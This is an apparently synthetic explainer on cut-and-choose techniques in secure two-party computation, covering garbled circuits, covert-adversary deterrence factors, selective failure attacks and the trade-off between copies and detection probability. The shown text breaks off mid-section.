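# Cut-and-choose protocols: what a given probability of catching a cheat costs

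## What is cut-and-choose, and what is a deterrence factor?

Cut-and-choose is a type of protocol in which one party prepares several pieces of work and a second party, by choosing freely among them, gives the first a reason to prepare them honestly. The name also describes a way for two children to divide a cake. One child cuts the cake and the other picks a half. The cutter gets the half that is left, so has a reason to cut evenly, and no parent needs to supervise. Schneier (2009), in *The Value of Self-Enforcing Protocols*, uses the cake as his first example of a protocol that works through incentives, since the cutter is able to cut unevenly but has no motive to.

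In the cryptographic version, one party prepares several copies of an object that the other cannot inspect without spoiling it. The second party picks some copies at random, has the first party open them, and uses the rest if the opened ones are in order. In *Cut-and-choose protocol* (Encyclopedia of Cryptography and Security, 2005), Crépeau describes the aim as convincing someone that data were constructed by an agreed method. He traces the idea to a 1977 protocol by Michael Rabin, in which one party persuades another that a number is the product of two primes of a particular form. He notes that these protocols usually leave a small probability that the check succeeds although the data are bad. Unlike a child who cuts a cake unevenly and loses out every time, a party that slips in one bad copy loses only if the other party opens it. More copies make that more likely, but each one takes work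 to make and send.

Much of the work on this trade-off concerns secure two-party computation, in which two parties want to compute a function of their private inputs. For example, two firms may want to know whether they are both willing to merge. Each firm's input is a bit, 1 if it is willing and 0 if it is not, and the output is the AND of the two bits, which is 1 only if both are willing. An unwilling firm should learn nothing about the other, since the output is 0 either way. If both firms trusted an intermediary, each could tell it their bit and the intermediary could announce the output. Secure computation aims for the same result without the intermediary. Neither party should learn more than the output, the output should be correct, and neither party should be able to choose its input based on the other's.

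### Garbling a single AND gate

A garbled circuit, Andrew Yao's method from 1986, is an encrypted form of a Boolean circuit that someone can evaluate on one input without learning that input or the intermediate values. The garbler builds the circuit, and the evaluator runs it. The textbook *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2022) explains the method starting from a single gate.

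The AND gate for the two firms has three wires: one for the garbler's bit, one for the evaluator's bit and one for the output. For each wire the garbler draws two long random strings, called labels. One stands for 0 and the other for 1, and only the garbler knows which is which. Call them X₀ and X₁ on the garbler's wire, Y₀ and Y₁ on the evaluator's, and Z₀ and Z₁ on the output. The garbler then encrypts the truth table row by row, using the two input labels of each row as the key:

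| Garbler's bit | Evaluator's bit | Labels needed to decrypt the row | Label inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | X₀ and Y₀ | Z₀ |
| 0 | 1 | X₀ and Y₁ | Z₀ |
| 1 | 0 | X₁ and Y₀ | Z₀ |
| 1 | 1 | X₁ and Y₁ | Z₁ |

In the textbook's version, the row for bits a and b is H(Xₐ ‖ Y_b ‖ i) ⊕ Z, where H is a cryptographic hash function, i is the gate number, ‖ joins strings end to end, ⊕ is bitwise XOR, and Z is the output label for that row. Anyone who holds both input labels, Xₐ and Y_b, can recompute the hash and recover Z. To anyone else, the row looks random. The garbler shuffles the four rows, because a row's position would otherwise reveal its bits, and sends them to the evaluator.

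Suppose the garbler's firm is unwilling and the evaluator's is willing. The evaluator then holds X₀ and Y₁, and a pointer bit attached to each label shows which row to decrypt. Decrypting that row gives Z₀. The evaluator can't decrypt the other three rows because each needs a label that the evaluator lacks. Z₀ is a random string, so the evaluator looks it up in a decoding table that the garbler sends with the circuit, and finds that it means 0. In a larger circuit, Z₀ would instead be an input label for the next gate. The evaluator can work through millions of gates this way and learn only the final output.

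The evaluator still needs the right labels. The garbler can send its own label, X₀, directly, because a random string does not reveal which bit it stands for. But if the garbler sent both Y₀ and Y₁, the evaluator could decrypt two rows and try out both inputs, and if the evaluator asked for Y₁ by name, the garbler would learn the evaluator's bit. The evaluator therefore gets its label through oblivious transfer, a protocol in which a receiver obtains one of a sender's two values and learns nothing about the other, while the sender does not learn which one the receiver chose. Yao's protocol runs one oblivious transfer for each bit of the evaluator's input.

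### How a garbler cheats, and what opening copies does about it

All of this assumes that the garbler encrypted the table the parties agreed on. *Authenticated Garbling* (Heath, 2025), a set of lecture notes, shows that a garbler can turn an AND gate into an OR gate just by replacing Z₀ with Z₁ in the second and third rows of the table. The evaluator still decrypts one row and finds a random string, and cannot tell whether it is the correct one.

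The swap lets an unwilling garbler learn whether the other firm wants to merge. The garbler enters 0, so the OR gate outputs the evaluator's bit, which the AND gate would have hidden. The garbler learns this bit when the evaluator reports the output, as it does in Yao's protocol. A willing evaluator sees the output 1 and wrongly believes that both firms want to merge. Heath observes that the same encryption that keeps an honest garbler's input private also hides the fraud.

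A dishonest evaluator is much less of a problem. It can only decrypt the rows for which it has labels. Evans and colleagues point out that, if the oblivious transfer is secure, an evaluator that departs from the procedure ends up with no valid output label. Protocols can therefore focus mostly on having the evaluator check the garbler.

Cut-and-choose provides that check. The garbler garbles the same circuit several times, with fresh labels each time, and sends all the copies to the evaluator, who picks some at random as check copies. To open a check copy, the garbler can reveal the short random seed from which it generated all the labels, and the evaluator rebuilds the circuit from the seed and compares. A copy left unopened and used to compute the result is an evaluation copy. No copy can serve both purposes, because an evaluator who knew both labels on every wire could identify the garbler's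 input from the labels it received. For the same reason, the garbler sends the labels for its own input only after opening the check copies. The simplest form uses two copies and opens one, so a garbler who spoiled one copy is caught with probability 1/2. If there are t copies and the evaluator opens all but one, the probability of catching a single spoiled copy is 1 − 1/t.

The garbler must also be unable to change what it committed to once it learns which copies the evaluator has picked to check. Sending the circuits in advance does not fix the labels. Aumann and Lindell noticed that a garbler could, at least in theory, build a circuit that works correctly under one set of labels and incorrectly under another, then hand over the good labels for the check copy and the bad ones for the evaluation copy. Their remedy is a commitment, a message that fixes a value without revealing it, so that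 the sender can open it later but cannot change it. A hash function is enough to make one. To commit to a value x, the sender picks a random string r and publishes H(x ‖ r); to open it, the sender announces x and r, and the receiver recomputes the hash. If the garbler commits to its labels when it sends the circuits, it cannot switch to a different set later.

### Three kinds of adversary

How much checking the evaluator needs to do depends on how the garbler might behave, and cryptographers long worked with two kinds of adversary. A semi-honest adversary follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. Evans and colleagues give the realistic example of parties who behave honestly today but cannot promise that nobody will break into their stored records later. Yao's protocol with a single garbled circuit is secure against a semi-honest adversary. A malicious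 adversary may do anything, whatever the risk, so a protocol that withstands it protects the honest party regardless of the other party's motives.

In 2007, general methods for security against malicious adversaries existed, but most were too slow to use, and far slower than protocols for semi-honest adversaries. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell proposed an intermediate kind, the covert adversary, which is willing to cheat only if it is unlikely to be caught. They argued that this describes many business, financial, political and diplomatic settings, where those involved cannot risk the embarrassment and bad press of exposure. Others had already suggested tolerating some cheating as long as detection was likely. Aumann and Lindell reported that none of them had defined this kind of security, and that some existing cut-and-choose protocols did not meet their new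 definition.

The definition of covert security covers every adversary, including fully malicious ones, and specifies each one's risk of being caught cheating. The word "covert" describes a motive, but the definition does not assume that an adversary has that motive. Whether the risk deters a particular adversary depends on what that adversary has to lose.

### The deterrence factor

The deterrence factor, ε, measures that risk as a number between 0 and 1. Aumann and Lindell show that its definition cannot simply require the honest party to catch any cheating adversary with probability at least ε. An adversary could play honestly 99% of the time and cheat in the remaining 1%. The probability of catching it would then be at most 0.01, so no protocol could meet the requirement with ε = 1/2.

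The definition therefore ties the probability of detection to the probability of cheating. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010), the journal version, states that if an adversary follows a strategy that can lead to a successful cheat with probability p, the honest parties catch it with probability at least ε·p. With ε = 1/2 and p = 0.01, the probability of catching it is at least 0.005. Over 10,000 runs, such an adversary would make about 100 attempts, and the honest party would catch at least 50 of them on average.

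In this setting, an adversary cheats successfully if it achieves something it could not have achieved had both parties used a trusted intermediary. For example, a firm cheats if it learns the other firm's bit through a disguised OR gate. Entering a false bit of its own is not cheating, because the firm could also lie to the intermediary.

The definition also requires the protocol itself to detect cheating. An honest party that catches a cheat must receive an explicit output naming the cheater, and the protocol must almost never name a party that behaved honestly. Without this second condition, a real cheater could always blame a technical fault. A party that stops halfway may count as having cheated, even if its computer crashed. Aumann and Lindell defend this rule on the grounds that a party can save its state to disk and resume, so a crash that destroyed the disk at the critical moment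 would look highly suspicious.

None of this prevents a successful cheat. If a garbler cheats and the evaluator does not open the corrupted copy, the garbler may learn the evaluator's private input or determine the result without the evaluator knowing. With ε = 1/2, a garbler who does not care about being caught can succeed in up to half of its attempts. The covert definition requires nothing at ε = 0. Conventional security against malicious adversaries is stronger, and a protocol that achieves it satisfies the covert definition for every value of ε.

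The definition has three versions of increasing strength. Under the first two, a cheater may keep what it learned even when caught, but under the third, a caught cheater learns nothing. Evans and colleagues report that the third became the standard, mainly because protocols that meet it are about as efficient as protocols for the weaker two.

### Notation and units of cost

From here on, ε stands for the guaranteed probability of catching an attempt to cheat, and δ = 1 − ε for the escape probability, the largest probability that a cheat succeeds unnoticed. Several of the original papers instead use ε for the probability of escape or failure. Papers on malicious adversaries often give only a "statistical error". For protocols that cut and choose among garbled circuits, the deterrence factor is 1 minus that error (Lindell, 2015, *Fast Cut-and-Choose-Based Protocols for Malicious and Covert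 Adversaries*). The error is usually written as a power of two. An escape probability of 2⁻¹⁰ is about one in a thousand, and 2⁻⁴⁰, a common target, is about one in a trillion.

The work needed to reach a given ε can be measured in circuits garbled, bits sent or time. The number of circuits is the simplest measure and does not depend on hardware. The number of bits follows from it and the size of the circuit. With 128-bit labels, the four-row table above takes 512 bits, so one copy of a circuit with a million such gates takes about 64 megabytes. Later techniques halve the table and remove the need for encryption in XOR gates, but each extra copy sent in full still adds its whole length. Time matters most to users but is hard to predict from the other two measures. In their survey *SoK*, De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025) ran many secure-computation protocols on the same tasks. They measured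 both delay and total data sent, because counts of gates and operations do not automatically translate into performance in practice. They found that limiting the capacity of the network link could change which protocol was faster.

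## How does opening all copies but one give a detection probability of 1 − 1/t?

With garbled circuits, the simplest way to reach a high deterrence factor is to send t copies, open t − 1 of them and compute with the remaining one. Aumann and Lindell built their two-party protocol this way. They took most of its steps from Yao's protocol and added a few commitments and a particular order of steps.

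### The protocol in order

1. The evaluator splits each bit of its input into m random shares. (This protects against an attack on the oblivious transfers, explained further down.)
2. The garbler draws labels for the evaluator's input wires, with a fresh pair for every wire in each of the t copies. The parties then run one oblivious transfer per share. In each transfer the evaluator receives the labels for its bit in all t copies at once.
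3. The garbler builds t garbled circuits using those labels and sends them all.
4. Along with the circuits, the garbler sends commitments to both labels on each of its own input wires, in every copy.
5. The evaluator picks one copy at random to keep closed and announces which one it is.
6. The garbler opens the other t − 1 copies. It reveals both labels on every input wire, the bit each label stands for, and the contents of the commitments.
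7. The evaluator decrypts every check copy in full and confirms that it is the agreed circuit. It also confirms that the commitments contain the labels it was just shown, and that the labels it received in step 2 match. If anything is wrong, or if the garbler sends nothing, the evaluator declares that the garbler cheated.
8. For the evaluation copy, the garbler opens the commitments to the labels for its own input, one per wire. The evaluator runs the circuit.

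The garbler has to send all the circuits before the evaluator chooses which to open, or it could spoil only the copy it knew would stay closed. It holds back the labels for its own input until step 8, because an opened copy would show which bits those labels stand for.

The commitments in step 4 stop the garbler from switching labels later. They cover only the garbler's own input wires, because the transfers in step 2 already guard against a switch on the evaluator's wires. The evaluator holds one label from every pair on its wires before it sees any circuit, and it compares those labels with the opened copies in step 7. The garbler shuffles each pair of commitments because the position of the one it opens in step 8 would otherwise reveal its input bit.

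The protocol runs the oblivious transfers before sending the circuits because of how its security is proved. To show that a dishonest evaluator learns only the output, Aumann and Lindell describe a simulator, an algorithm that plays the garbler's part without the garbler's input. The simulator extracts the input from the evaluator's choices in the oblivious transfers, gives it to the trusted intermediary, and receives the correct output in return. It then places a fake circuit, which always produces that output, among the t copies. If the evaluator asks to open the fake, the simulator rewinds the evaluator and tries again, which takes about t attempts on average. If the circuits came first, the simulator would have to build the fake before it had the output.

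Step 7 treats a failure to respond as cheating. If the garbler could stop without penalty, it could spoil one circuit and break off whenever the evaluator asked to open it. The evaluator would never catch it, and it would succeed in one run out of t. Aumann and Lindell also give a version that does not punish a party for stopping. The garbler prepares t packages, where package i contains the openings of every copy except copy i, plus the garbler's input labels for copy i. The evaluator fetches one package by oblivious transfer, so the garbler does not learn which copy stays closed and must decide whether to stop without knowing whether a spoiled copy will be opened. The packages are large, but the garbler can send them encrypted in advance and use the transfer only for short keys. This version needs one extra oblivious transfer, and all the transfers have to be secure against malicious adversaries.

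In the protocol as described, only the evaluator gets a result. To get one too, the garbler supplies three random strings r, a and b as extra inputs. The circuit computes the garbler's result y, masks it as α = r + y, and computes the tag β = a·α + b. The evaluator passes α and β to the garbler but learns nothing about y from them. If the strings are n bits long, the evaluator has only a 2⁻ⁿ chance of altering the result without the garbler noticing.

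### Why one bad copy escapes with probability 1/t

The garbler has fixed every circuit and every label by the time the evaluator announces its choice. Each copy is either good, meaning that it decrypts to the agreed circuit, or bad, and the garbler cannot open a bad copy so that it looks good. The probability of detection therefore depends only on how many copies are bad.

- If there are none, the evaluation copy is correct.
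- If there is exactly one, the evaluator leaves it closed with probability 1/t. Otherwise the evaluator opens it and catches the garbler.
- If there are two or more, the evaluator always catches the garbler, because only one copy stays closed and at least one bad copy is among those it opens.

So the garbler's best plan is to spoil a single copy, which the evaluator catches with probability 1 − 1/t. Choosing the number of spoiled copies at random doesn't help the garbler, because no number gives it more than a 1/t chance of escaping detection. As long as exactly one copy stays closed, the evaluator can't improve on 1 − 1/t against bad circuits by changing how it chooses that copy. Any uneven rule would leave some copy closed with probability greater than 1/t, and a garbler that knew the rule would spoil that copy.

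A garbler that the evaluator catches this way has learned nothing about the evaluator's input. Apart from its side of the oblivious transfers, it has received only the number of the closed copy, which doesn't depend on that input. The protocol can therefore meet the strongest of the three versions of covert security, in which a caught cheater gains nothing.

### Selective failure, and why the evaluator splits its input

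The argument so far covers only bad circuits. A garbler can also cheat by sending t good circuits and tampering with the oblivious transfers.

In the two-firm example, ignoring the shares for now, suppose the garbler's firm is unwilling to merge and wants to know whether the evaluator's firm is willing. In the oblivious transfer, the garbler offers the correct label Y₁ but replaces Y₀ with a junk string. A willing evaluator asks for Y₁, finds that every check passes, and finishes normally. An unwilling evaluator receives the junk string, which does not match the label in the opened copies, and accuses the garbler. The garbler learns the evaluator's bit either way and is caught only if that bit is 0.

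This is a selective failure attack, in which whether the victim aborts reveals part of its private input. More copies don't help, because the attack doesn't tamper with the circuits. A protocol with this weakness meets only the weakest version of the covert definition. The two stronger versions require a cheater's risk of detection to be independent of the honest party's input, but here the risk depends entirely on that input.

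Aumann and Lindell fix this by making the bits in the oblivious transfers random, a technique they took from earlier work by Lindell and Benny Pinkas. The evaluator replaces each input bit with m shares whose XOR equals the bit. It tosses a coin for each of the first m − 1 shares and sets the last one to give the correct XOR. With m = 3, a 1 might become 0, 1, 0 or 1, 1, 1. The parties garble a slightly larger circuit that first XORs the shares back together, so the result doesn't change. Any m − 1 of the shares are uniformly random whatever the original bit was.

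If the garbler now spoils labels on fewer than m of the shares, chance alone determines whether the evaluator receives a spoiled label, so the garbler learns nothing about the real bit. To learn anything, the garbler has to spoil a label on every share. Suppose it spoils the label for 0 on all m. The evaluator avoids the spoiled labels only if every share is 1, and since m − 1 of the shares are random bits, this happens with probability at most 2^(−m+1). For m = 3, an evaluator whose bit is 1 avoids them a quarter of the time, while one whose bit is 0 never does.

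Receiving a junk label isn't quite enough to convict the garbler. The garbler can confine the junk to the labels for a single copy. The evaluator can prove the fraud only if it opens that copy and sees the mismatch. If that copy happens to be the evaluation copy, the evaluator finds that it cannot run the circuit, and the protocol has it report an abort rather than a cheat. To catch the garbler, then, the evaluator must receive at least one junk label, with probability at least 1 − 2^(−m+1), and must also open the right copy, with probability 1 − 1/t. It makes these two choices independently, so the probabilities multiply:

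ε = (1 − 1/t)(1 − 2^(−m+1))

A garbler that spoils a circuit is still caught with the higher probability 1 − 1/t. The guarantee has to hold for the attack that is hardest to catch, so the whole protocol's deterrence factor is the lower probability.

| Copies (t) | Shares per input bit (m) | 1 − 1/t | 1 − 2^(−m+1) | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 0.5 | almost 1 | just under 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.667 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
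| 10 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.998 | 0.898 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.96 | 0.9375 | 0.9 |
| 11 | 8 | 0.909 | 0.992 | 0.902 |

The first four rows are Aumann and Lindell's settings, with 128 substituted for their security parameter in the first row. Each share requires one oblivious transfer per input bit, and each copy requires a whole circuit. Using two copies with 128 shares is a poor trade-off, because adding a third copy reduces the transfers per input bit from 128 to 3.

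Using 25 copies with 5 shares instead of 10 copies with 10 shares halves the oblivious transfers but sends 15 more circuits. For a circuit with a million gates, at 64 megabytes a copy, that adds almost a gigabyte, so the change only makes sense if the input is long and the circuit is small. The setting in the last row, which follows from the same formula, reaches a detection probability of 0.9 with fewer than half the circuits of the 25-copy setting and three more transfers per input bit.

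The oblivious transfers themselves must also have a deterrence factor of at least ε. Aumann and Lindell estimate that their own transfer protocol needs five times the resources when this factor rises from 1/2 to 9/10.

### What each extra copy adds

Going from t copies to t + 1 raises the detection probability by 1/t − 1/(t + 1), which is 1/(t(t + 1)). The third copy adds about 17 percentage points, the eleventh adds 0.9 of a point, and the 101st adds a hundredth of a point. Each takes as much work to garble as the first. Goyal, Mohassel and Smith's *Efficient Two Party and Multi Party Computation against Covert Adversaries* improved on the Aumann–Lindell protocol soon afterwards, and a garbler can save bandwidth by sending short hashes of the check copies instead of the circuits. Neither changes the relation between t and ε.

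A bad circuit escapes detection with probability δ = 1/t, so halving δ requires doubling the number of copies. A detection probability of 0.99 requires 100 copies, and 0.999 requires 1,000. An escape probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ would require about 1.1 trillion copies, which is about 70 exabytes for the million-gate circuit.

By contrast, each extra share per input bit halves the probability that the evaluator misses the junk labels, so 41 shares are enough to bring it down to 2⁻⁴⁰. The probability halves because a cheater has to be lucky in m − 1 separate coin tosses, and each extra share adds another toss. Extra copies help less because the cheater only has to guess one number between 1 and t, and each copy adds just one more number to that range.

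Cryptographers call a probability negligible if it eventually falls below one over any polynomial in the security parameter as that parameter grows. Both parties have to finish in polynomial time, so t can be at most polynomial, and 1/t is not negligible. Aumann and Lindell make this point about their oblivious transfer protocol, and it also applies to the circuits. They show that under the strongest version of their definition, a protocol whose ε is negligibly close to 1 is as good as one that is secure against malicious adversaries, apart from what the honest party outputs when it detects a cheat. Opening all copies but one can't achieve such an ε, because the garbler can win with a single bad copy if it stays closed. Designs that evaluate several copies avoid this problem by forcing the garbler to corrupt many of them.

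### The same check on keys and ciphertexts

The counting argument works for any object, not just a garbled circuit, that one party can prepare in several copies, fix in advance and open on demand. Aumann and Lindell use it again inside their oblivious transfer protocol, with encryption keys and ciphertexts as the copies.

In this protocol the receiver prepares the copies and the sender checks them. The sender has two values, x₀ and x₁, and the receiver wants one of them. The protocol uses homomorphic encryption, which allows anyone to multiply an encrypted number by a known number without decrypting it. The receiver sends two ciphertexts, one containing 1 and the other 0, with the 1 in the position of the value it wants. The sender can't tell which ciphertext contains the 1. It multiplies the first by x₀ and the second by x₁ and returns both. The receiver decrypts them and gets the value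 it wanted from one and 0 from the other.

A dishonest receiver could encrypt 1 twice and get both values. To prevent this, the receiver prepares k pairs of ciphertexts, each containing a 0 and a 1 in random order, and the sender has it open all the pairs but one. The receiver says how to order the two ciphertexts in the remaining pair only after this, so the opened pairs reveal nothing about its choice. A receiver with one bad pair escapes detection with probability 1/k, as does a garbler with one bad circuit.

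The receiver could also try to generate its encryption keys dishonestly, so the protocol runs the same check on the keys beforehand. The receiver generates k sets of keys and reveals the randomness used to generate all but one of them. If the encryption scheme lets the sender recognise a valid public key by looking at it, the parties can skip this check, because cut-and-choose is only worth doing for things the other party can't inspect directly.

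The deterrence factor is still 1 − 1/k even though there are two checks. A receiver that cheats at one check faces that check's full detection probability, and one that cheats at both must escape detection at both. With the junk labels, by contrast, two things had to go right for the evaluator to catch a single cheat.

For one transfer, the receiver generates 2k key pairs and 2k ciphertexts. With k = 2, Aumann and Lindell estimate that this takes about four times as much work as comparable protocols that guarantee only privacy. The parties can reuse the keys for any number of simultaneous transfers and make one random choice for all of them. For a long input, the work spent on keys therefore becomes insignificant, but each transfer still needs 2k ciphertexts. A receiver that spoils the ciphertexts for even one transfer is detected with the same probability, 1 − 1/k.

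### Applying the method to other protocols

Damgård, Orlandi and Simkin (2020), in *Black-Box Transformations from Passive to Covert Security with Public Verifiability*, describe opening all copies but one as the common blueprint of covert two-party protocols. The parties run a semi-honest protocol k times in parallel, open k − 1 of the runs, and use the last for the real computation. They have to open the check runs late enough that nobody can still cheat in the remaining one, but early enough that the opened runs contain no private inputs. Garbled circuits suit this well because the garbler finishes garbling before any input is involved. Many other protocols use the inputs from the first message.

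Damgård and colleagues give two compilers, general recipes that turn a semi-honest protocol into a covert one. The first avoids the difficulty by handling only protocols without private inputs. It is still useful because many protocols begin with a preprocessing phase that only produces random numbers with a known relation, such as shares of random a, b and c with c = a·b. These numbers make the later computation on real inputs fast.

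In the compiler, each party picks a random seed for each of the k runs, then uses oblivious transfer to obtain some of the other's seeds without revealing which ones. They carry out all k runs. Each party's randomness comes partly from its own seed and partly from a string supplied by the other, so neither controls its own randomness. Both sign the record of the messages. Each party then recomputes what the other should have sent in the runs for which it holds the seed, and any difference is evidence of cheating. The signatures make that evidence convincing to an outsider. The oblivious transfer is there because a cheater that knew which runs were being checked could stop before signing. The packages in Aumann and Lindell's modified protocol deal with the same problem.

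With k runs, this compiler's ε is below 1 − 1/k. With garbled circuits, only the garbler's work needs this kind of check. Here either party can cheat, so both have to check, and they need at least one run that neither has opened. In the basic version, each party therefore checks fewer than half of the runs, and ε is 1/2 − 1/k for even k. With ten runs, each party checks four and ε is 0.4, whereas opening all but one of ten garbled circuits catches a bad circuit with probability 0.9.

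To get above 1/2, the parties can check more runs and start again whenever no unchecked run is left. With k = 3 and two checks each, ε is 2/3, and they need three attempts on average, or nine runs. If each party checks all but one of k runs, both leave the same run unchecked with probability 1/k. They therefore need about k attempts of k runs each, so reaching 0.9 takes around 100 runs.

Lower values can still be worthwhile. Damgård and colleagues apply the compiler to the preprocessing phase of SPDZ, a protocol for computing on secret-shared numbers. They estimate that for ε = 1/3 the resulting preprocessing is roughly three times as fast as the best preprocessing that is secure against malicious adversaries. Preprocessing takes up most of SPDZ's running time, so the whole protocol speeds up by about the same factor.

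Their second compiler accepts private inputs and uses virtual parties instead of copies of the whole protocol. Each real party simulates v virtual parties and splits its input into v shares, one for each, much as the evaluator does against selective failure. All 2v virtual parties then run a semi-honest protocol together. Each real party holds the inputs and randomness of c of the other's virtual parties, without the other knowing which, and checks every message they send. A party can't cheat without making at least one of its virtual parties misbehave, so the other party catches it with probability at least c/v. If c is smaller than v, the inputs stay hidden because the checking party lacks at least one share.

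Checking all but one of the virtual parties again gives a detection probability of 1 − 1/v. For ε = 0.9, two people with one input each would run a protocol for twenty parties, and it would have to stay private even if nineteen of them pooled what they knew. The virtual parties also can't compute the result directly, because a semi-honest protocol may reveal its output bit by bit. A cheater could see the first few bits and then decide whether the rest was worth the risk. The compiler prevents this by having the virtual parties compute only shares of the output, which they combine at the end.

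Other compilers cover computations with more than two parties. When a majority of the parties are honest, covert security can add little overhead. *From Passive to Covert Security at Low Cost* (Damgård, Geisler and Nielsen, 2009) gives a compiler that catches cheating with probability 1/4, using about twice the resources of the semi-honest protocol plus an overhead that depends only on the number of inputs. *Efficient Compiler to Covert Security with Public Verifiability for Honest Majority MPC* (Attema, Dunning and colleagues, 2022) also assumes an honest majority, but its compiler works on any semi-honest protocol for three or more parties and produces evidence that outsiders can check. *Multiparty Computation with Covert Security and Public Verifiability* (Scholl, Simkin and Siniscalchi, 2022) allows all but one of the parties to be corrupt.

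## How can detection come close to certainty with few copies?

The evaluator can keep several copies closed instead of just one, run them all, and combine their outputs so that one bad copy can't change the result. The garbler then needs several bad copies to go undetected, and the escape probability falls much faster with each extra copy.

### Taking the majority output

The simplest way to combine the outputs is a vote. In *Secure Two-Party Computation via Cut-and-Choose Oblivious Transfer*, Lindell and Pinkas have the evaluator open half of the s copies, run the other half on the same inputs, and accept the most common output. To force a wrong result, the garbler needs at least half of the unopened copies to be bad, or about a quarter of all the copies. A tie is enough for the garbler because it leaves the evaluator without a majority.

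Suppose the evaluator opens five of ten copies. The garbler has to spoil three, and all three have to stay closed. The first stays closed with probability 5/10. If it does, the second stays closed with probability 4/9, and then the third with probability 3/8. Multiplying these gives an escape probability of 1/12, only slightly lower than the 1/10 from opening nine of the ten copies. If the evaluator opens half of twenty copies, the garbler needs five bad ones, and the escape probability falls to about 1/62. With half of forty opened, the garbler needs ten, and the probability is 1/4,588, compared with 1/40 for opening all but one.

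If e of the s copies stay closed and the garbler spoils b of them, the escape probability is C(e, b)/C(s, b), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. When the evaluator opens half, this probability is a product of about s/4 fractions, which start at 1/2 and shrink towards 1/3. Every four extra copies add another fraction, so the escape probability falls exponentially. Lindell and Pinkas put it at about 2^(−0.311s), so an escape probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ requires 128 copies. For their 2007 protocol, they had proved a bound of only 2^(−s/17), which requires 680 copies. Others had conjectured that the true figure for that protocol was 2^(−s/4), which would require 160.

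According to shelat and Shen in *Two-output Secure Computation With Malicious Adversaries*, the evaluator does slightly better to open about three-fifths of the copies than half. Opening more copies makes it more likely to find any given bad one, but leaves fewer for the majority vote, so the garbler doesn't have to spoil as many. With three-fifths opened, the escape probability is 2^(−0.32s), and 125 copies are enough for 2⁻⁴⁰. This is only three fewer than when half are opened, and checking a copy takes more work than evaluating one, which offsets some of the gain. No other fixed share does better as long as the majority of the unopened copies decides the output, so getting far below 125 copies requires another way to combine the outputs.

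### Why the evaluator can't report a disagreement

Good copies all produce the same output on the same inputs, so if two outputs differ, the evaluator knows that the garbler cheated. But Lindell and Pinkas show that stopping to accuse the garbler would give away part of the evaluator's input. In their example, the garbler builds one bad copy that works normally for one value of the evaluator's first input bit and outputs garbage for the other, so an accusation would reveal that bit.

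In the merger example, suppose the garbler's firm is unwilling and enters 0, so every good copy outputs 0. The garbler spoils one copy so that it outputs 0 if the evaluator's firm is willing and 1 if it is not. If the evaluator opens half of the copies, the spoiled copy stays closed with probability 1/2. A willing evaluator then sees only 0s and finishes as usual. An unwilling evaluator sees a single 1 among the 0s, and if it stops, the garbler learns the evaluator's bit.

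This is another selective failure attack, but the trap is in a circuit rather than in the oblivious transfers. Adding copies doesn't help, because the garbler needs only one bad copy, and that copy stays closed half the time.

The evaluator therefore has to accept the majority output and keep quiet about the disagreement. Lindell calls this absurd, since the evaluator knows that the garbler is cheating but can't do anything about it. Taking the majority also wastes copies. One good closed copy produces the right output, but the evaluator can't tell which output is right, so it needs most of the closed copies to be good.

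### Making one good copy enough

In Lindell's protocol, first presented in 2013, the evaluator obtains the garbler's private input when two closed copies produce different outputs. It then computes the correct result itself, without revealing that the outputs differed.

For this to be safe, the evaluator must be able to prove that the outputs disagreed, and it must be unable to fake the proof against an honest garbler. The garbler therefore uses the same pair of labels on each output wire in every copy. Good copies always give the evaluator the same label from each pair. Two copies with different outputs give it both labels for at least one wire, and that pair is the proof. The protocol runs as follows:

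1. The evaluator tosses a coin for each of the s copies to decide whether to check it or evaluate it, and makes sure that at least one stays closed. It keeps its selection secret.
2. The parties run a special form of oblivious transfer. In the check copies the evaluator receives both labels on each of its input wires, and in the evaluation copies it receives only the label for its actual bit. The garbler doesn't learn which copies are which.
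3. The garbler sends all the circuits, together with commitments to the labels on its own input wires and hashes of the output labels.
4. The evaluator announces its selection and proves that it has only one label per input wire in the evaluation copies. The garbler sends the labels for its own input in those copies, and the evaluator runs them.
5. The parties run a second, much smaller secure computation. The garbler enters its input x. The evaluator enters the two conflicting output labels if it has them, and random strings otherwise. If the labels form a genuine pair, the evaluator receives x. If not, it receives nothing. The garbler receives nothing in either case.
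6. The garbler opens the check copies, and the evaluator inspects them. If any is bad, the evaluator stops.
7. The garbler proves that it used the same input in every evaluation copy and in the second computation. The evaluator then outputs the result, which it either read from the circuits or computed from x and its own input.

The parties run the second computation whether or not the outputs conflicted, so the garbler can't tell whether they did. The check copies stay closed until step 6 because opening one reveals both labels on every output wire, and a dishonest evaluator could use the pair to obtain an honest garbler's input. Without the proof in step 7, the garbler could find out where the evaluator's result came from by entering one input in the circuits and a different one in the second computation.

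The evaluator catches the garbler if any check copy is bad, and gets the correct result if any evaluation copy is good, either because no other output contradicts the good copy's output or because a contradiction reveals x. A cheat can therefore succeed only if the garbler spoils every evaluation copy and no check copy. The garbler has a 1/2 chance of guessing correctly how each copy will be used, so it guesses correctly for all s copies with probability 2^(−s). Reaching 2⁻⁴⁰ takes 40 copies, less than a third as many as under the majority rule.

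### Opening copies independently or opening exactly half

The garbler has to guess the evaluator's entire selection, so the evaluator benefits from having as many equally likely selections as possible. If it opens exactly four of eight copies, there are C(8, 4) = 70 selections, and the garbler guesses right with probability 1/70. If it tosses a coin for each copy to decide whether to open it, there are 2⁸ = 256 selections, or 255 once it rules out opening all eight, and Lindell gives the escape probability as 1/256. The garbler also knows how many copies to spoil when the number of check copies is fixed, but not when the evaluator uses independent coin tosses.

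For an escape probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, opening exactly half takes only 44 copies instead of 40. The difference matters more when there are few copies.

If spoiling all the closed copies is enough to cheat, no other way of choosing among eight copies can bring the escape probability below 1/255. There are only 255 ways to leave at least one copy closed, and a garbler that knows how the evaluator chooses can guess the most likely one. *Amortizing Garbled Circuits*, by Huang, Katz and colleagues, describes 2013 protocols of this kind as optimal for a single execution, though spreading the checks over many executions reduces the number of copies each one needs.

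### Why the deterrence factor is 1 − 2^(−s+1)

Lindell's protocol achieves a deterrence factor of 1 − 2^(−s+1), lower than the 1 − 2^(−s) that an escape probability of 2^(−s) would suggest, because some cheats fail without the evaluator being able to report them.

Suppose the garbler spoils just one of eight copies. The 255 possible selections then fall into three groups:

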